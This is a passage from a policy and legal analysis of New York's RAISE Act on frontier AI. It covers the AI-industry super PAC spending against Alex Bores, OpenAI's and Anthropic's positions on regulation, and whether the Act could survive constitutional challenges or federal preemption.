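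The industry lobbied, Hochul then asked for a weaker bill, and lawmakers copied most of the final text from California. Those events are documented, but it is only an inference, though a reasonable one, that the lobbying caused the changes. Phillips-Robins and Singer thought that Hochul's shift likely reflected a view that California's approach was less vulnerable to industry blowback. Hochul also had a legitimate reason to match California, since doing so weakens the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. New York's final text is still stricter than California's in several ways, so the industry didn't get everything it could have wanted.

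Removing the ban on risky releases may matter less than it seems, because the ban depended on the developer's own judgment. It would still have given the attorney general a case against a company that ignored its own alarming test results. The new definition of an incident could matter more often. Under the June wording, the Hugging Face break-in would probably have been easier to classify as reportable, since nobody would have had to show injury or deception.

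### The fight over Alex Bores

In November 2025, while Hochul was still deciding whether to sign, a network of super PACs called Leading the Future announced that it would target Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. According to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), the network's stated mission is to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority," and it wants a national approach to AI standards.

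Four people gave about $75 million of the $75.5 million that the main super PAC had raised by the end of March 2026. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. WYSU (2026) reported that Anthropic gave $20 million in February to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, which opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws without adequate federal protections. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor, pledged another $3.5 million to help Bores, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026).

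Groups spent $27.41 million on the primary, with $19.26 million supporting Bores and $8.15 million opposing him, according to Federal Election Commission (FEC) data cited in AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. In *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026), a spokesperson for Leading the Future said that "Anthropic and its allies" had started the spending war and that "any claim that we oppose regulation is flat wrong."

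Bores lost on June 23 to Micah Lasher, another state assemblymember, by 35% to 39.1% with 87% of ballots counted (Strauss (2026), in *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*). Bores's allies outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, so the amounts spent do not by themselves explain his loss.

Lasher had other advantages. The retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, backed Lasher, as did Hochul, who had signed Bores's bill six months earlier. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million in support, and observers already expected Lasher to win, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg (2026)). The money for Bores may even have hurt his campaign, because Lasher suggested in a debate that Bores would be beholden to the tech donors (Fortune (2026)). With this many possible causes, one close race isn't enough to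 determine whether the attack ads caused Bores's four-point loss or made no difference.

Leading the Future may have cared more about frightening other politicians than about winning the seat. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that both networks were partly sending a signal that the industry would target politicians who led a push for regulation without it, while its rival would support those who led one. If so, the signal was muddled, because Lasher pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores and promised to take no cues from either company. Bores later said that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI," according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

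### The November midterms

Leading the Future did badly in November's competitive races. Two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina, who lost. Most of the network's roughly $10 million in general-election spending went to safe seats, where a win is little evidence of its influence. Public First also had losses, because most Republicans backed by either side in the closest races were defeated, as Stan reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Transformer nonetheless concluded in a November analysis that pro-safety groups did well overall.

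Molly White, who tracks technology companies' political spending, found that the side backed by crypto and AI groups lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided (*Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026)). But crypto groups supplied about $170 million of the two industries' $250 million, so her count doesn't isolate the effect of AI money. A strong year for Democrats also explains many Republican defeats. The results are decent evidence that the industry can't reliably win competitive seats by spending, but much weaker evidence that people were voting for frontier safety rules.

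### Where the companies stand

OpenAI's stated position on regulation has changed considerably since 2023. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models that year. Licensing would go further than any of the three state frontier laws. By July 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, was promoting "reverse federalism," in which states pass matching laws that add up to a national standard. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) praised the California, New York and Illinois laws and listed independent audits among the essential elements, so OpenAI now supports stronger audit requirements than New York's. Lehane also argued that states should not manage significant national security risks or conduct highly technical reviews, because federal experts have the resources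 and access to classified systems.

Lehane praised New York's law three weeks after a group partly funded by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent millions to defeat the law's co-author. Brockman's donations were personal, and OpenAI does not appear among the top donors in Transformer's tracker. Still, a legislator in Albany might understandably pay more attention to the attack ads than to the blog post. Brockman has since told staff that there are no plans for a second $25 million gift, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, attributed his decision to pressure from employees. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

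Anthropic's donations match its public statements more closely. It tentatively supported an amended version of SB 1047 and then endorsed SB 53, while saying that frontier safety is "best addressed at the federal level" (The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*). In June 2026 it asked Congress not to block state laws unless a "rigorous" federal law covers catastrophic risks (Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026)). It also has a commercial interest in the dispute. White told WYSU that the political antagonism mirrors Anthropic's corporate competition with OpenAI.

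The two companies' stated positions are fairly close. Both accept the state laws for now and want a national standard, though Anthropic has been more explicit about what Congress must pass before it overrides the states. Both will probably support New York only until Congress offers a federal law they prefer.

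## Whether New York's law could be struck down or overridden

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued over the RAISE Act or SB 53. That could change within weeks, because large developers must register in New York by January 1. A briefing from the law firm Skadden, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), warned last January that the Justice Department might challenge the RAISE Act.

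A developer can challenge a law in federal court when it is about to take effect, without first violating it, if the developer faces a credible threat of enforcement. A large frontier developer does, since it must register or stop operating in New York. A trade association could sue on such a company's behalf. A start-up below the computing threshold probably couldn't sue, because the Act imposes no requirements on it. Some claims would be premature for any plaintiff, such as an objection to the size of a fee that DFS hasn't yet calculated.

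OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly accepted the state laws for now, so the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are more likely to sue. xAI sued over a California law on training data in December 2025, shortly before it took effect, and over Colorado's AI Act almost three months before its effective date.

### What the president and federal agencies can do without Congress

Federal law overrides state law, but an executive order can do so only if the Constitution or Congress gives the president authority for it. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* concluded that Executive Order 14365 does not preempt state law and that any challenge would need further agency action or a court case. Alan Butler, who runs the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws," according to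 Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) supports Butler. President George W. Bush had told state courts to give effect to an international court's judgment on foreign prisoners. The Supreme Court held that Texas did not have to obey, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given the president that power.

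The FTC has a somewhat better argument. Congress has banned deceptive business practices, so a state law that forced a company to deceive its customers would conflict with a federal statute, and the statute would prevail. EPIC told the commission in July that it "does not have the authority to preempt state law." That is a good objection to the FTC's proposed policy statement, which would not have the force of a regulation. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's stated view that its labeling rules overrode state lawsuits. But EPIC's objection doesn't fully rebut the argument that the statute itself would override a conflicting state law.

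The RAISE Act offers little support for that argument because it is a disclosure law. It forbids developers to mislead the public about catastrophic risk, and the text published by the New York State Senate lets them redact the documents they release where federal law requires it.

The FCC would have more trouble overriding New York's law. Its authority covers communications by wire and radio, and a frontier model is neither a telephone service nor a broadcaster. The commission could argue that AI now runs through communications networks, or that state AI rules obstruct telecommunications services, which it has some power to protect.

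The most relevant ruling is *New York State Telecommunications Association v. James*, decided in 2024 by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. New York had required internet providers to offer low-income households broadband for as little as $15 a month. The providers argued that an FCC order deregulating broadband overrode the state law. The court disagreed by two votes to one. It held that the FCC had given up its power to set broadband rates when it classified broadband as a lightly regulated information service, so it couldn't stop states from setting them. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. To override a state AI law, the FCC would first have to show that it had ever had the power to regulate AI developers.

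### Does the Act burden interstate commerce too much?

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states. Courts have long held that this power implies a limit on the states, even when Congress hasn't acted. Under this doctrine, called the dormant Commerce Clause, a state usually can't discriminate against out-of-state businesses, and it can't impose a burden on interstate commerce that clearly exceeds the local benefit.

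The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The Supreme Court let stand California's ban on selling pork from the offspring of sows kept in very tight confinement, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. All nine justices rejected a rule that would make a state law almost automatically invalid because it controls business practices elsewhere. The producers also argued that the law's burdens outweighed its benefits. They lost that argument by only five votes to four, and the five did not agree on their reasons. Six justices left room for courts to weigh burdens against benefits in future cases.

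Opponents of state AI laws think they can distinguish AI from the pork case. A post on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, argued that farmers can afford separate pens for California, but training a second frontier model to satisfy one state is a billion-dollar undertaking, so any change to training would affect the model that everyone else uses. The American Innovators Network, which lobbies for start-ups, has also invoked the Commerce Clause against state AI laws. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued that Congress should govern the national AI market and states should police harmful uses within their borders. They warned that proposals in California and New York risked imposing out-of-state costs far above the local benefits.

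This is a serious argument against a state law that changes how companies train models. Perault and Ramaswamy wrote in September 2025, when New York's bill still included a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. The final Act instead lets a company choose and describe its own safeguards, so no company has to train a separate model for New York. A court would mostly weigh the burden of paperwork and fees against the state's interest in preventing mass deaths, and New York should win. The proposed second version of the Act, with possible limits on computing resources, would be much easier to challenge.

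The US Chamber of Commerce has argued that one state may not regulate business in another, a theory known as extraterritoriality. R Street Institute's *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness* made a similar complaint about New York and California. The Supreme Court rejected the broad form of this theory in *Ross*, but left intact the idea that a state can't directly regulate out-of-state transactions that have no connection to it. New York's lawmakers seem to have had this in mind, since the Act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. The words "in part" could still leave the Act open to challenge. If a lab in San Francisco has one engineer in Brooklyn using an unreleased model, New York could demand a summary of the risks from the model's internal use, even though most of that use happens in California.

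The Act also faces a small risk of a discrimination claim. It exempts academic research at accredited colleges in New York but not at colleges elsewhere, and courts strike down most laws that openly favor in-state interests. An AI company would struggle to make this claim, because university research does not really compete with the company's products. If a court did find discrimination, it could remove the exemption and leave the developers' duties in place.

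### Can New York make companies write about catastrophic risk?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. A developer could argue that whether AI might kill fifty people is a matter of opinion and public controversy, and that New York is forcing it to publish its views.

The best precedent for that argument is *X Corp. v. Bonta*, decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. A California law required large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In September 2024 the court held that these reports probably violated the First Amendment, because they compelled companies to take positions on politically sensitive subjects and were not ordinary commercial speech. California's description of the law as a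 transparency measure did not change the result. The state later settled and agreed not to enforce those reporting requirements.

New York would reply that it is asking companies about their own products, much as other laws require safety information about drugs or cars. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can usually require a business to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about what it sells. The Second Circuit relied on that case in 2009 to uphold New York City's rule that chain restaurants post calorie counts. The Ninth Circuit's decision about X does not bind courts in New York.

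But a judge could decide that the lenient test doesn't apply, because a risk assessment is less certain than a calorie count and a frontier AI framework isn't an advertisement. The requirement to publish a justification for each material change to a framework seems especially vulnerable to a challenge, since companies must disclose their reasons as well as their practices. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are safer because they go confidentially to a regulator, and businesses in many industries have to send regulators similar documents.

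California's other test case, *xAI v. Bonta*, involves AI directly. xAI challenged AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. The trial court refused to suspend the law while the case continued, and xAI's appeal was before the Ninth Circuit in late April 2026, according to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The refusal is encouraging for New York, but it is not a final ruling. New York's law may also be easier to defend because, unlike AB 2013, it expressly lets developers redact trade secrets.

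### The Colorado lawsuit

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required developers and users of AI systems for decisions such as hiring, lending and housing to take reasonable care to protect people from discriminatory treatment or effects. xAI sued on April 9, 2026, claiming that the law compelled speech, burdened interstate commerce, was unconstitutionally vague and violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection.

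The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24, raising only an equal protection claim. It argued that Colorado forced companies to discriminate by making them liable for unintended differences in outcomes between groups. It also objected that the law exempted systems meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The Justice Department's (2026) announcement quoted an official who said that states could not require companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology."

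Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked it three days later, according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026). Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, counted this as the first win for the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force. It was a win in practice, but the state had already agreed to pause enforcement before the court acted. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement for the law, and Broadband Breakfast reported that no court had ruled on either challenge by then.

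The equal-protection claim would be very weak against the RAISE Act, which doesn't mention race or sex and has no exemption for diversity programs. Its duties depend on computing power, revenue and the risk of mass harm. A developer could complain that New York treats large companies differently from small ones, but courts almost always accept such economic distinctions if they have a rational basis.

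xAI's other three claims could be reused in New York. The vagueness claim has some force, given how hard it is to say whether July's Hugging Face break-in showed "materially increased catastrophic risk," but courts tolerate more vagueness in a business regulation with civil penalties than in a criminal law. The Justice Department, meanwhile, has not yet tested the argument it would most need. Cooper and colleagues noted that its Colorado complaint did not mention effects on interstate commerce.

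Colorado's officials were also unusually willing to back down. Polis and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, had both criticized the law before the lawsuit. New York's attorney general has just created a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, so New York is less likely to back down quickly if it is sued.

### Where New York is more exposed than California

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* called some of the Act's provisions "a marked departure" from California's law. Most of these provisions give a challenger something more to contest.

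The most obvious target for a challenge is the bar on operating without a disclosure statement. A developer could call it a license to speak, since the developer must file papers and pay before offering a model that produces text. But DIGIT has no express power to refuse a filing, and the filing has nothing to do with the content of the text the model produces.

The ownership list raises a privacy question. DIGIT must publish a list of registered developers, and New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) excludes only their contact details, so DIGIT might be able to publish the names of private investors too. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's demand for the names of charities' major donors. Investors in a company have a weaker claim to anonymity than donors to a cause. DIGIT could also reduce the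 legal risk by keeping investors' names confidential.

The fees' legal vulnerability depends on how DFS divides them among companies. If DFS bases each company's share on worldwide revenue, an out-of-state company could argue that it is paying for much more than its activity in New York. A formula based on business in the state would be easier to defend.

California also requires quarterly summaries of internal-use risk, but many of the leading labs have their headquarters there, so the state is regulating conduct within its own borders. The same duty in New York's law often covers work done in California.

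DIGIT's rulemaking power is mainly a future risk. Davis Wright Tremaine expected that DFS might seek a leading role in AI, as it did in cybersecurity. Each ambitious rule would give companies a new reason to sue, including in state court. New York's highest court has struck down rules in which an agency made policy choices that belonged to the legislature, including a state smoking ban in 1987. But in 2022 the court upheld a DFS rule on the sale of life insurance and annuities, a decision the department could cite in defending new rules.

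If a court struck down one of these provisions, the rest of the Act would probably stay in force, because the Act has a severability clause. New York could lose the registration system, for example, and still require frameworks and incident reports.

### What an act of Congress would displace

Congress, unlike the president, can override New York's law. New York's best constitutional objection would come from *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress may not simply order states to pass or not pass particular laws. That objection might help against a bare moratorium on state AI laws, but it would do little against the FRONTIER Act, which regulates developers directly and displaces state rules on the same subjects.

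The Act expires with this Congress, but LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party, so its wording could easily return in a later bill. Section 9(b) of the July version bars only "new substantive obligations" in its three areas, and the bill does not define "new." New York could argue that the word protects laws already on the books. "New" could also mean duties that federal law doesn't already impose, in which case New York could keep any duties identical to federal ones. But the ban covers enforcing laws as well as adopting them, which suggests that it would displace existing laws, and the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan suggests the same.

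The table assumes that Section 9(b) applies to existing laws. If it does, no duty under New York's law is clearly safe from preemption. Whether the registration duty is preempted is a close question, because the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) mentions registration, but only in a passage about third-party audits and verification.

The last column applies floor preemption, which Trahan proposed in November, and assumes the federal duties stay as they were in July. Several of New York's current duties are no stronger than the federal ones, and the federal bill has its own disclosure statement, with yearly renewal and fines of $10,000 a day. So floor preemption would mainly protect New York's freedom to demand more later. Much would also depend on who decides whether a state rule is "more protective," and on whether they compare single duties or whole laws.

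| New York duty | Section 9(b) as introduced | Floor preemption |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework | Displaced | Arguable: the duties are similar, but New York covers some companies that spend too little on AI to meet the federal test |
| Follow that framework | Arguable: this is conduct, and the three areas are disclosure, auditing and incident reporting | Arguable: the duty is the same, though the federal bill adds a yearly audit |
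| Publish transparency reports | Displaced | Mostly displaced: the federal bill asks more of smaller developers |
| Avoid false or misleading statements about risk | Arguable: general fraud laws survive, but this rule targets AI developers | Safe: New York's rule covers more kinds of statement |
| Send summaries of internal-use risk | Displaced | Arguable: the schedule is the same, but the federal wording more clearly requires an assessment |
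| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Displaced | Displaced: the federal definition covers more incidents |
| Report imminent danger within 24 hours | Displaced | Arguable: the duties are nearly identical |
| File a disclosure statement before operating | Arguable, but probably displaced | Displaced: federal renewal is more frequent and the fines are higher |
| List the company's owners | Arguable: ownership is not information about catastrophic risk | Arguable: the federal list is almost identical |
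| Pay a share of DFS's costs | Arguable: a fee is outside the three areas, but DFS would have little left to administer | Safe, to the extent that it pays for duties that survive |
| Obey further reporting rules from DIGIT | Displaced | Safe if the rules go further than federal law |
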